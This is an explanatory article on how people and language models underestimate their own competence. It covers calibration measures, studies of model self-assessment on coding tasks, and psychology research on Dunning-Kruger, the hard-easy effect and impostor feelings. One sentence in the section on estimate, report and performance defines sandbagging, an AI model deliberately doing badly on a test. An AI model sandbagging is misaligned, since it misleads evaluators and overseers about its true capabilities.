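# Underestimating One's Own Competence, in People and in AI Systems

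## What does it mean to underestimate one's own competence, and how is it measured?

Underestimating one's own competence means expecting to perform worse than one actually does. Psychologists have studied this error for about half a century, mostly as an exception within the much larger literature on overconfidence. More recently, researchers have also studied it in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Both people and models can estimate how likely they are to succeed at a task. Such an estimate is called a self-assessment, and it can be wrong.

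*The Imposter Phenomenon in High Achieving Women* (Clance and Imes, 1978) drew on therapy and teaching with more than 150 successful women. Many of them believed they had fooled everyone about their intelligence. One went into her comprehensive doctoral examination sure it would expose her as a phony. Her chairman told her afterwards that her answers were excellent and her paper was among the best he had seen in his career.

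Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) report the nearest equivalent for a model in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 100 software repairs and asked the same model at intervals how likely the work was to succeed. Its estimates averaged 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% three quarters of the way through, below the 27% of repairs it went on to complete. The estimates fell more on the repairs that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points). Such pessimism was unusual in this experiment. Across three models and every way of asking, 11% of the estimates for successful repairs were below 30%, while 62% of the estimates for failed repairs were 70% or higher.

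### Estimate, report and performance

Other people know the doctoral student's estimate of her competence only through her report, which can differ from what she believes. People underestimate their competence when their estimate is lower than their performance, and understate it when they claim less than they believe, whether from modesty, habit or strategy.

Suppose a student privately expects 90% on an exam, tells her classmates she will be lucky to get 50%, and scores 70%. She has overestimated herself by 20 points and understated her expectation by 40. A researcher who had only her remark and her mark would wrongly record that she had underestimated herself by 20 points. Clance and Imes's patients underestimated themselves in private without understating their competence in public. They kept their doubts secret, typically revealing them only after several sessions of therapy. Performance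 can also fall short of ability, as when a student deliberately fails an exam or an AI model deliberately does badly on a test (AI researchers call this sandbagging).

Experimenters can try to bring people's reports closer to their actual estimates by rewarding accuracy. In *Overconfidence over the lifespan* (Prims and Moore, 2017), participants guessed the weights of ten people from photographs, then gave a probability for each score they might have achieved, from zero to ten. They earned lottery tickets under a proper scoring rule, a payment formula that makes reporting honest probabilities the best strategy. There is no obvious equivalent of this reward for a language model. Most studies of models assume that the stated number is the model's actual estimate, which may be reasonable.

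### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguished three errors that researchers call "overconfidence", each of which has an opposite.

Overestimation is believing that one's result was better than it was, and underestimation is the reverse. A student who answered five of ten quiz questions correctly but believes she got three right has underestimated her score. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high relative to others, as when a student thinks he came top but half the class beat him. Underplacement is ranking oneself too low. Moore and Healy cite an experiment in which participants gave themselves, on average, a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the indigenous vegetation of the Amazon. The true average must be near 50%, since one of the two usually wins.

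Overprecision is too much certainty in a belief on any subject. Psychologists usually test for it by asking people for a range that is 90% certain to contain some figure, such as the length of the Nile. People's ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. Underprecision, which would produce ranges that are too wide, is rare. Moore and Healy found that rewording the question reduces overprecision but doesn't produce underprecision.

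The errors can pull in different directions in one head. Prims and Moore imagine someone who is sure of having scored below 60% on an exam and come last, when in fact the score was 75% and about average for the class. That person has underestimated and underplaced, and is overprecise as well, being far too sure of a wrong belief. Their calculations for the first two are simple:

overestimation = own expected score − own actual score

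overplacement = (own expected score − others' expected score) − (own actual score − others' actual score)

Suppose the student expected to score 55% and thought the class would average 80%, but the student's score and the class average were both 75%. Overestimation is 55 − 75, or −20 points. Overplacement is (55 − 80) − (75 − 75), or −25 points. It subtracts the actual difference because a person who believes they are worse than others may be right. To measure overprecision, Prims and Moore compared how widely other people's scores varied with how widely the participant thought they varied.

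Much of the research cannot distinguish overestimating one's chance of being right from being too certain of one's answer. About three quarters of the studies of overestimation that Moore and Healy surveyed measured confidence one question at a time, for example by asking whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone and how sure the person was. On a single question, the two errors are the same. This method also cannot detect people who are certain they will fail. Anyone certain that "precious stone" is wrong would switch to "liqueur", so sensible confidence on a two-option question never drops below 50%. People can be certain they will fail a whole exam or a task they haven't yet attempted, but only questions about the whole exam or task will reveal this. Most quiz-style tests of language models have the same limitation.

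### The confidence gap and calibration

The simplest measure of direction is a subtraction. Take N tasks. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of success on task i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The confidence gap is average confidence minus average accuracy:

gap = (1/N) Σ pᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

The gap between confidence and performance is average confidence minus success rate, so it is positive when someone is overconfident and negative when they are underconfident. If someone attempts 100 tasks with an average confidence of 75% and succeeds at 90, the gap is 75 − 90, or −15 percentage points.

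Calibration is a stricter standard. A speaker is well calibrated if, of all the tasks they called 80% likely, about 80% succeed, and likewise at every other level of confidence. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the tasks into bins by stated confidence, takes the difference between accuracy and average confidence within each bin, drops the sign, and averages the results with each bin weighted by its number of tasks:

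ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of tasks in bin m, and accₘ and confₘ are that bin's accuracy and average confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) used ten equal bins plus an eleventh for answers given with exactly 100% confidence.

The vertical bars turn −15 and +15 into the same number, so ECE doesn't distinguish underestimation from overestimation. In Michael and colleagues' results, OpenAI's o3 was right 97% of the time on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, but only 82% confident on average. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 85% of the time on a set of true-or-false questions, but 99% confident. Both have an ECE of 0.15, although o3 was underconfident by 15 points and Gemini was overconfident by about 14. This is why Michael and colleagues report the gap separately.

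The same thing happened within a single run in the software experiment. Between the halfway and three-quarter marks, Claude Opus 4.5 went from 10 points overconfident to 10 points underconfident, while its ECE rose only from 0.19 to 0.21.

The gap can also miss miscalibration, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Someone who gives 95% on half the tasks and 55% on the other half, and gets 75% of each half right, has a gap of zero but an ECE of 0.20. The ECE is never smaller than the size of the gap. The two are equal when every bin errs in the same direction, and the ECE is larger when bins err in opposite directions. People and models are often overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones (the hard-easy effect), so the average gap on a test that mixes the two can be near zero even when the person or model is miscalibrated on almost all of it.

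### Discrimination

Neither measure settles something that matters a good deal in practice: whether confidence is higher on the tasks that will succeed than on those that will fail. This is discrimination, and the standard measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a graph, but the number has a plain meaning. Pick at random one task that succeeded and one that failed. The AUROC is the probability that the successful one had the higher stated confidence, with a tie counting as half:

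AUROC = P(pᵢ > pⱼ) + ½ P(pᵢ = pⱼ), where task i succeeded and task j failed

A value of 1 means that every success had higher confidence than every failure, while random guessing would give 0.5.

The example with 90 successes and 10 failures has 900 such pairs, and a gap of −15 points is compatible with any result on them. One speaker might state 80% confidence on each success and 30% on each failure, which gives an average of 75% and an AUROC of 1. Another might state 75% on every task. The average and the gap are the same, but all 900 pairs are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5.

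| Stated confidence | Successes out of 100 | Gap (points) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on each success, 30% on each failure | 90 | −15 | 0.21 | 1.0 |
| 75% on every task | 90 | −15 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 90% on every task | 90 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.5 |
| 75% on every task | 60 | +15 | 0.15 | 0.5 |

The speaker with perfect discrimination has the worst ECE in the table, but is still the one to consult for most purposes, because checking every task they rated below 50% finds all ten failures and no successes. The speaker who says 90% every time is perfectly calibrated, but giving every task the same rating doesn't help anyone find the failures.

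Constant pessimism is therefore easy to correct, since anyone who knows about it can add the missing points. Poor discrimination is much harder to fix from outside. Kaddour and colleagues show the contrast with GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding model whose estimates for finished repairs had an ECE of 0.42 and an AUROC of 0.58. Statistical rescaling cut the ECE to 0.01, but this kind of rescaling only stretches and shifts the estimates, so the tasks stay in the order the model had put them.

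Small tests also measure discrimination imprecisely. On the same 100 repairs, Claude Opus 4.5's estimates before starting work had an AUROC of 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.78. The estimates could therefore be quite useful or no better than chance.

### Before the task, after it, and in general

A self-assessment also depends on when it is made. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) distinguishes in-advance confidence, an estimate of success before any attempt, from after-the-fact confidence, an estimate that an answer already given is correct. The doctoral student's dread was an in-advance judgment, as is the estimate a manager would want before handing over a job.

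Researchers must take some care to get a model's estimate before it starts solving the task. Barkan and colleagues asked models for their chance of success on each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and had them attempt the tasks separately. Many recent models write out long hidden reasoning before they reply and could solve a short task there before giving a forecast, so the experimenters set the reasoning allowance to zero. *Blind Spots* (2026) similarly asks each model for its probability of success on longer command-line tasks, showing it only the task description and requiring an answer before it takes any action. On one of the paper's two benchmarks, the gap ranged from +13 points for the large model GLM-5.2 to +38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

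Estimates made before and after the same task can differ sharply. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, one repair involved a new dark-mode setting for a web browser. Before the work began, the model estimated a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was having to supply the exact name of an internal setting without being able to look it up. Shown the finished code, the same model raised its estimate to 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the repair failed. The later estimate draws on more information, but that includes an answer that can look plausible even when it is wrong.

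Some tests only look like after-the-fact self-assessment. In one of their question sets, Michael and colleagues told the model that it had already answered a question and asked how confident it was, but the answer came from the data set, and half of the answers were deliberately false. This measures how well a model can spot an error and is weak evidence of how it rates its own work.

Self-assessments differ in breadth as well as timing. A prediction about passing an exam can be checked within weeks, but a general belief about one's intelligence has no such natural test. Clance and Imes's patients held low opinions of themselves at both levels. One, with two master's degrees, a doctorate and numerous publications, considered herself unqualified to teach remedial college classes in her own field. Researchers can check a model's general view of its ability by asking it to estimate a figure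 that someone else has measured. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked models to estimate their own score on the Epoch Capability Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, and Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's line of small models, gave similar estimates of their own scores, and recent models generally guessed too low. On programming and command-line tasks, by contrast, every model in Barkan and colleagues' experiments and in *Blind Spots* gave advance estimates that were too high on average. A model could therefore underestimate its overall ability and still overestimate how well it will do on a particular task.

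### Reading confidence from a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. This teaches it grammar, facts and considerable skill. The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably behave as an assistant. Developers then train it further on examples of good replies, on people's judgements of which replies are better, and on tasks such as programming where a computer can check the result. This second stage, called post-training, improves the model's abilities and also shapes how it talks about them. For instance, Michael and colleagues suggest that if people prefer confident-sounding answers, training on their preferences may teach a model to report more confidence than its accuracy supports.

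Researchers most often measure a model's confidence from what it writes, usually by asking for a number. These numbers are coarse. In Michael and colleagues' test on human lifespans, 91% of the numbers from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% of those from models that reason at length before answering.

Token probabilities can be used to estimate a model's confidence without relying on what it writes about itself. Before producing each token, the model computes a probability for every token it might produce, so on a multiple-choice question one can look up the probabilities for "A", "B", "C" and so on and rescale them to sum to 1. Michael and colleagues did this for GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, and the token probabilities tended to be higher than the stated confidence. A gap of this kind, such as a token probability of 95% and a stated confidence of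 85%, is only weak evidence of understatement, because these models had reasoned in writing first. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, the token "C" becomes very likely whether or not C is right. Stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than the token probabilities.

Confidence can also be inferred from choices. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of contracts for programming tasks, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. If the probability of success is p, accepting a contract earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars on average, so a model that cares only about expected profit should accept whenever p is above 50%. Each decision would then show whether the model's working estimate of p is above or below 50%. But real decisions also depend on attitudes to risk. After a few contracts, some of them failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting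 only about half of the offers, while its stated probabilities had fallen much less. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as caution about losses. The stated probabilities may also have been higher than the working estimates behind the decisions, and choices alone cannot separate the two explanations.

These methods can disagree about a single answer. In an example from *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 was asked how to bring on a sneeze that will not come, and it correctly chose looking into sunlight. Its confidence score was high when the researchers asked repeatedly and checked whether the answer stayed the same, another common way to measure confidence. The score was much lower when they rated the wording, which included phrases such as "I think" and "not completely confident". It is hard to say that the model underestimated itself here, because it may only have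 a hedging style.

*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) tested eight small open models with and without the chat template, the hidden formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. With the template, the models produced more disclaimers like "I'm just an AI" and fewer phrases like "I feel". In three of the models, adding or removing a direction in the internal activity also raised or lowered the rate of disclaimers. A model's modest remark about itself may therefore depend as much on the formatting of the conversation as on any estimate of what it can do.

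## When do people underestimate themselves?

People tend to underestimate their scores on easy tasks and their rank on hard ones. Top performers also tend to rank themselves too low. Psychologists had reported these patterns by 1999 and have argued since then about how much comes from the way people think and how much from the arithmetic of comparing a guess with a score.

### Easy questions

In 1977, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern known as the hard-easy effect. They gave people questions with two possible answers and asked how likely each chosen answer was to be right, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. In one task, people had to say whether a child in Europe or in Asia had made a drawing. They were right 53% of the time, but their average confidence was between 65%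 and 70%, according to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. On easier questions, the overconfidence shrank and then turned into underconfidence. The crossover came at about 75% correct, according to Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*.

Juslin and colleagues also pooled 130 sets of results from two-option quizzes. In 95 of them, the experimenters had picked the questions by hand or did not explain how they chose them. Across these, the trend ran from 20 points of overconfidence when people got half the questions right to 17 points of underconfidence when they got them all right. In the other 35, the experimenters had drawn the subjects of the questions at random, for instance from a list of the world's countries. The trend there was flatter, from 12 points of overconfidence to 14 points of underconfidence.

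Average confidence was 73% in both groups of studies, but people got only 64% of the hand-picked questions right and 72% of the random ones. Juslin and colleagues think hand-picked quizzes contain too many questions on which sensible reasoning gives the wrong answer, because question writers like surprising facts. People apparently didn't allow for this. If confidence stays at 73% however hard the questions are, it will be too high on hard quizzes and too low on easy ones.

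A person can show the same pattern while reasoning perfectly well. Suppose a test mixes easy questions, which she gets right 95% of the time, with equally many hard ones, which she gets right 55% of the time, and she cannot tell which are which. Her best estimate for every question is 75%. She is perfectly calibrated overall, but an experimenter who sorts the questions by difficulty will find her 20 points underconfident on the easy ones and 20 points overconfident on the hard ones. Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and Pouget (2014), in *Relation between Belief and Performance in Perceptual Decision Making*, worked out the mathematics of this hard-easy effect for visual judgements. They showed that it can also arise when someone expects a different mix of difficulties from the one the experimenter uses. Merkle (2009) argued that nearly every kind of judge will show the effect in realistic conditions,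 so its presence is poor evidence of bias.

In some tasks people seem underconfident even when the task is hard. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual metacognition and self-esteem*, showed 35 students two boxes of dots for 0.3 seconds and asked which box had more. One box always held 313 dots, and the other held 60 more on easy trials and 24 more on hard ones. After each of 160 answers, the students rated it on a six-step scale from "definitely wrong" to "definitely right". If the steps stand for equal intervals between 0% and 100%, the published scores imply that the students' confidence was about 25 points below their accuracy on easy trials and 22 points below on hard ones. The students were about 12 points more accurate on the easy trials but, by this conversion, only about nine points more confident.

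That conversion is open to doubt because it counts "possibly right" as 60%, so a student who uses those words when she is 75% sure will look underconfident because of the wording. At the end, the students also rated their whole performance from "terrible" to "excellent", and Zhang and colleagues found that these ratings averaged 17 points below the share of correct answers. This is weaker evidence, because blind guessing gets half the answers right, so a student who scored 75% could reasonably call that middling.

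This problem affects comparisons between groups less. In a second experiment with 62 students, those with low self-esteem were as accurate as those with high self-esteem but more underconfident, by 24 points compared with 17 on the same conversion. In a third, with 72 students, overall ratings fell 25 points short of accuracy after an unusually hard practice round and critical feedback, and 4 points short after an easy practice round and praise. Accuracy was about the same in both conditions.

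### Hard skills

Difficulty has the opposite effect on how people rank themselves. Justin Kruger (1999) asked students to place themselves among their classmates at eight skills, on a percentile scale where 50 means exactly average. He had sorted the skills into easy and hard by asking 39 other people how good they were at each. Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022), in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, reproduce his averages:

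| Easy skill | Average self-placement | Hard skill | Average self-placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 65.4 | Telling jokes | 46.5 |
| Riding a bicycle | 64.0 | Playing chess | 27.8 |
| Saving money | 61.5 | Juggling | 26.5 |
| Using a mouse | 58.8 | Programming | 24.8 |

Nobody measured how well these students juggled, but their true percentiles must have averaged about 50, so as a group they ranked themselves far too low. Kruger called this the below-average effect. A wish to feel superior cannot explain it, though it might explain why people overrate their driving.

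Kruger proposed that this happens because people think about their own skill and largely forget about everyone else's. Someone who drops the balls concludes that she is a poor juggler, without considering that most of her classmates would drop them too. The students had also rated their own ability and their classmates' ability separately, so this idea could be tested. For juggling, students' ratings of their own ability strongly predicted where they placed themselves relative to their classmates, with a standardised weight of 0.89. Their ratings of their classmates had a weight of only −0.16, which was not statistically significant. Someone making a proper comparison would give much more weight to the classmates' ability.

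Korbmacher and colleagues repeated the study in a preregistered replication with 756 American online workers and found the same pattern, with smaller effects. They also gave some participants easier or harder versions of each skill, such as juggling two balls or four, and telling a joke to a friend or to a live audience at a comedy club. People given the easy versions tended to place themselves above average, and those given the hard versions tended to place themselves below. Because the same eight skills produced both results, the pattern does not depend on something peculiar to juggling or chess.

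Part of the effect may come from how people use the answer scale. *When good = better than average* discusses the possibility that people answer a question about rank as if it were about quality, so that "below average" just means "bad at it". This is a serious worry for vague scales but less so for percentiles, which have a fairly clear meaning. Even so, some students may have used a low percentile to say that they cannot juggle.

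### Too low a score, too high a rank

On an easy test, people underestimate their score but overestimate their rank, and on a hard test they do the reverse. Moore and Small (2007) attribute the errors in rank to people having better information about their own performance than about other people's. The same idea can explain the errors in score.

Suppose a student normally expects everyone, including herself, to score 60% on a test. She then takes an easy test on which everyone scores 90%. The test feels easy, so she raises her estimate of her own score, but because she is not certain, she raises it only two thirds of the way, to 80%. She knows less about how her classmates did, so she raises her estimate for them only a third of the way, to 70%. On a hard test, where everyone scores 30%, the same reasoning lowers her estimates to 40% for herself and 50% for the others.

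| | Everyone's true score | Her guess for herself | Her guess for others | Error in her score | Error in her standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 90 | 80 | 70 | −10 | +10 |
| Hard test | 30 | 40 | 50 | +10 | −10 |

On an easy test, a student underestimates her score but overestimates her rank among her classmates. On a hard test, she makes the opposite errors. She can do this without being vain or insecure. Prims and Moore point out that within a single subject, people who overestimate their scores also tend to overestimate their rank. But when the difficulty changes, the two errors move in opposite directions, because difficulty affects everyone's score and she notices the change mostly in her own.

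### The best performers

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, are best known for showing that people who do badly on a test tend to think they did well, a pattern now called the Dunning-Kruger effect. The same experiments produced some of the most cited evidence of underestimation. Cornell students took a test and then estimated their percentile and their number of correct answers. The quarter of students with the highest scores, the top quartile, ranked themselves too low every time. In the three studies that recorded both kinds of estimate, their results were:

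| Test | Students in the study | Top quartile's actual percentile | Their estimate | Actual number correct | Their estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 45 | 86 | 68 | 16.9 of 20 | 14.0 |
| Grammar | 84 | 89 | 70 | 16.4 of 20 | 16.9 |
| Logic puzzles | 140 | 90 | 79 | 10 of 10 | about 9 |

The top students estimated their own scores much more accurately than their rank. On the grammar test, they overestimated their scores by half a question. On the logic puzzles, they underestimated by about one question, but they had all scored full marks and could not have guessed too high. Only the logical reasoning test gives much evidence that they underestimated their scores, and with 13 students in the top quartile, that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

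Kruger and Dunning concluded that the best students misjudged their classmates' performance, not their own. These students had found the right answers and assumed that most other people had too, an error psychologists call the false-consensus effect. To test this, Kruger and Dunning invited the 19 top grammar students back after four to six weeks and had each mark five other students' tests. They chose tests that reflected the range of scores in the class, and told the students so. The top students then reviewed their own tests and raised their estimated percentile from 70 to 80, about half the distance to their true average of 89. Their estimate of how many questions they had got right hardly changed, as one would expect if they had learned only about other people.

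The 17 students from the bottom quartile also marked five tests, but they did not lower their estimates, which if anything rose slightly. They were worse at marking, too. One weakness of the study is that no group of top grammar students re-rated themselves without marking any tests. But in the logic-puzzle study, top scorers who spent the interval on an unrelated task did not change their estimates, so looking at their own test again is probably not enough to explain why the top grammar students raised theirs.

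### The statistical objection

Top performers could rank themselves too low even if they had no special blind spot about other people. Suppose that everyone, good or bad, guesses their percentile by the same rule:

estimate = 50 + 0.3 × (true percentile − 50)

Regression to the mean can make strong performers look too modest. When two measures are only loosely related, people who are extreme on one are on average less extreme on the other. Suppose people have some idea of where they stand, but not much, so that their guesses are only 0.3 times as far from the 50th percentile as their actual rank. Someone at the 90th percentile then guesses 50 + 0.3 × 40 = 62, and someone at the 10th guesses 50 − 0.3 × 40 = 38. The strong performer seems to underestimate their rank by 28 points and the weak one to overestimate it by 28, although neither has more insight than the other.

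In Kruger and Dunning's logical reasoning study, students' estimates of their performance correlated only weakly with their actual performance (0.05 to 0.19), and none of the correlations was statistically significant. On average, the top quartile guessed they had 14.0 correct answers and the bottom quartile guessed 14.2. A critic in Fortune (2023) wrote that neither group's self-assessment was terrible. If everyone guesses 14, those who scored 17 will appear to underestimate themselves and those who scored 10 will appear to overestimate themselves.

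Kruger and Dunning had expected this objection. They replied that regression should make the top and bottom quartiles equally wrong, whereas in their studies the bottom quartile's errors were nearly four times as large. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller (2002) answered that people also tend to rate themselves above average, an argument that *Why the unskilled are unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) sets out and then disputes. If 15 points are added to everyone's estimate in the formula, someone at the 88th percentile guesses 76 and someone at the 12th guesses 54. The errors are then about 12 points too low and 42 points too high, a ratio of about 3.6 to 1. The difference in the size of the errors is therefore no evidence that weak performers are worse judges of themselves.

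Katherine Burson, Richard Larrick and Joshua Klayman (2006) took this further by pointing out that the added amount depends on the task. If a test feels easy, everyone ranks themselves high, and if it feels hard, everyone ranks themselves low. Adding or subtracting 15 points gives:

| True percentile | Neutral test | Test that feels easy | Test that feels hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38 | 53 | 23 |
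| 50 | 50 | 65 | 35 |
| 90 | 62 | 77 | 47 |

On the hard test, the best performers are off by 43 points and the worst by only 13. Burson and colleagues found this reversal in three studies that used trivia quizzes, word games and similar tasks. People's estimates of their rank depended heavily on whether they took an easy or a hard version, and very little on how well they did. After a hard version, poor performers looked quite accurate, while top performers ranked themselves far too low.

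Ehrlinger and colleagues, who included both Dunning and Kruger, replied that the original tests were not easy. Students had answered only 49% to 66% of the questions correctly, and the weakest still ranked themselves above average. But the low scores are a weak answer to Burson, whose account concerns how hard a test feels. On the logic puzzles, students got 4.9 out of 10 right on average and thought they had got 6.6, so the test evidently felt easier than it was.

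### Luck and the ends of the scale

In the worked example, the person at the 90th percentile who guesses 62 really has underestimated her standing, even though regression explains her mistake. But some apparent underestimation comes from the measurement.

Luck is one reason top scorers seem to underestimate themselves. Suppose a student who would average 80% over many versions of an exam scores 90% on a good day, and estimates 80%. He has underestimated that day's score by 10 points but judged his ability correctly. Any group of top scorers contains more than its share of people who had a good day, so its members will, on average, seem to underestimate themselves even if they know their own ability perfectly. When Krueger and Mueller estimated the effect of luck on scores in two data sets and corrected for it, much of the underestimation among top scorers disappeared, along with much of the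 overestimation among low scorers.

The limits of a percentile scale can also make skilled people look too modest. On a scale that stops at 99, someone at the 95th percentile can guess 40 points too low but only four points too high. If her guesses are equally likely to miss by 20 points in either direction, she will say 75 when she guesses low and 99, the maximum, when she guesses high. Her average guess will be 87, eight points below her true rank, even though she has no tendency to underestimate herself.

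Both problems also affect the hard-easy effect. When people get every question right, their confidence can match their accuracy or fall short of it, but cannot exceed it. Luck distorts the results because accuracy is used twice, first to decide which tests were easy and then to calculate the gap between confidence and accuracy. Juslin and colleagues illustrate this with four cases in which true accuracy and average confidence are both 75%. By chance, two come out at 80% correct and two at 70%. The first two then look underconfident by five points and the other two overconfident by five, producing a perfect hard-easy effect without any bias.

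To remove this problem, Juslin and colleagues split the questions in each of 17 data sets from their own laboratory, using one half to measure how easy the material was and the other to measure the confidence gap. They also corrected for the ends of the scale. Before these corrections, the confidence gap fell by 6.3 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy. Afterwards it fell by 2 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The corrected trend still implied 6 points of underconfidence on questions that everyone gets right. Juslin and colleagues warn that errors in the two corrections could add up, so the exact size of the remaining effect is uncertain, but the original effect was clearly inflated.

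The same double counting turns up in recent work. Knof, Berndt and Shiozawa (2024), in *Prevalence of Dunning-Kruger effect in first semester medical students*, asked 426 German students to grade their own oral anatomy exam before they learned the result. They subtracted the real grade from the self-assessed one, found that this difference had a correlation of −0.59 with the real grade, and read this as a pronounced Dunning-Kruger effect. But a negative correlation was close to inevitable. Given how widely both sets of grades varied, blind guessing would have produced a correlation of around −0.76. The simple counts are more informative. Of the students, 46.0% underestimated their grade and 35.5% overestimated it, though the average self-assessed grade was only a quarter of a point below the average real grade on a 15-point scale.

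### Are weak performers really worse judges of themselves?

Comparing quartiles cannot show whether people of low ability are worse judges of themselves, according to Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020). They asked 929 people to estimate their own intelligence and then gave them a standard reasoning test. If people of low ability are worse judges, their estimates should scatter more widely around the overall trend, and the trend should bend at the low end. Instead, the trend was essentially straight and the scatter about equally wide throughout, as one would expect from regression to the mean plus a general tendency to rate oneself highly. Gignac and Zajenkowski concluded that the Dunning-Kruger effect is mostly a statistical artefact. Their evidence is strong for intelligence, but people may judge their general intelligence differently from how they judge their performance on a test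 they have just finished.

Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths (2021) modelled how a perfectly rational person would judge their own performance. The person starts with an expectation about their ability and uses the rules of probability to combine it with imperfect evidence about whether each answer was right. Even if everyone's evidence is equally good, the starting expectation pulls all estimates towards it, so weak performers overestimate themselves and strong performers underestimate themselves. But when Jansen and colleagues fitted the model to large repetitions of the grammar and logic studies, it matched the data better if weak performers were also less able to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. On this account, regression produces much of the pattern, and weak performers' poorer insight adds to their overestimation.

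Kruger and Dunning's best evidence for such a difference is an experiment on the logic puzzles. The bottom quartile had solved an average of 0.3 puzzles out of 10 but thought they had solved 5.5. Kruger and Dunning gave a random half of all the students a ten-minute lesson on the relevant logic, then asked everyone to look over their original answers. Bottom-quartile students who took the lesson lowered their estimate from 5.3 to 1.0, while those who didn't raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. Regression to the mean cannot explain this, since the scores stayed the same and only the students' knowledge changed. The lesson also led the best students to raise their estimated percentile from 78 to 87, probably because it confirmed that their method had been correct.

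Ehrlinger and colleagues then studied university exams and college debating tournaments, where people had experience of the task and reasons to care. Poor performers still greatly overestimated themselves after the researchers corrected for luck in the scores. They did so even when rewarded for accuracy, which suggests that they were not just pretending to be confident. In a further analysis of existing data, the researchers traced poor performers' errors mainly to misjudging their own results. They hold that misjudging other people matters more among top performers.

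This dispute is mostly about the weakest performers. Explaining why strong performers rank themselves too low doesn't require a defect of insight, since all the accounts predict this error when people know little about the competition. The grammar experiment fits that prediction well, but it can't distinguish false consensus from ordinary ignorance of other people's results, because either would lead top students to raise their estimates after marking five weaker tests. It does show that part of the error was real and that information could correct it.

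Strong performers may underestimate their own scores only slightly. Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Unskilled and unaware*, asked 653 students in the United Arab Emirates to estimate their marks after a course quiz. The top quartile scored 88.8 out of 100 on average and guessed 86.2, while the bottom quartile scored 46.9 and guessed 71.0. The top quartile's shortfall of 2.6 points is small enough that luck and the 100-point maximum could explain a good part of it.

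Coutinho and colleagues also asked the students how confident they were in their estimates. Among top students, those whose estimates were further off were less confident in them, while among the weakest students they were more confident. The researchers take this as evidence that good students partly know when they have misjudged themselves. But in every quartile, students who gave higher estimates were also more confident in them. Because the largest errors are mostly underestimates among top students and overestimates among the weakest, this tendency alone could explain both results more simply.

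The below-average effect holds up best against the statistical objection. Regression pulls high and low estimates towards the middle but leaves a group's average unchanged, so it cannot explain why Kruger found an average self-ranking at the 26.5th percentile for juggling, when the true average is 50. Luck cannot explain the gap either, because it helps some people and hurts others. Nor can the ends of the scale, which limit errors equally in both directions for a group whose true average is 50. The experiments of Burson and colleagues and of Korbmacher and colleagues also varied the difficulty of tasks, and people ranked themselves lower when the tasks were harder. The largest underestimates of rank should therefore come from people who are very good at something that nearly everyone finds hard.

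## Do people who play down their ability believe what they say?

Some do and some don't. When experimenters paid Japanese students to judge their test results accurately, the students' modesty vanished, so they had probably been modest out of politeness. American women rated their maths and science results lower than equally successful men did, even in private and after learning their scores, which suggests they believed their ratings.

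### The impostor phenomenon

The best-known example of capable people doubting themselves is the fear of exposure that Clance and Imes described in 1978, popularly called impostor syndrome. Clance told The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, that her students often expected to fail their next exam, although they had never failed one and had excellent grades. One said, "I feel like an impostor here with all these bright people".

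Psychologists now usually measure these feelings with questionnaires. The Clance Impostor Phenomenon Scale (1985) has 20 statements, including one about being afraid of not living up to praise. On the shorter Impostorism Scale (Leary, Patton and colleagues, 2000), people rate statements such as "I tend to feel like a phony" from 1 (not at all characteristic of me) to 5 (extremely characteristic).

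People who score high on impostor scales tend to explain away their successes. *Connecting the Dots Between Mindset and Impostor Phenomenon* (Noskeau, Santos and Wang, 2021) describes how this can keep their doubt going. Someone who is worried about a task either prepares far too much or puts it off and then rushes. If she succeeds, she credits hard work or luck, so she never concludes that she is good at it. But in one study the paper cites, female academics who credited their success to effort felt less like impostors.

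Research reviewed in *Impostor Phenomenon and L2 willingness to communicate* (Brauer, Barabadi and colleagues, 2023) found that impostor scores are unrelated to actual performance. Weak performers are then as likely as strong ones to have high scores, and a weak performer who doubts her ability may be right, so a high score doesn't show that the self-doubt is mistaken. The questionnaires also don't produce an estimate that a researcher could compare with a result. A student can fear being found out and still correctly expect 85% on an exam.

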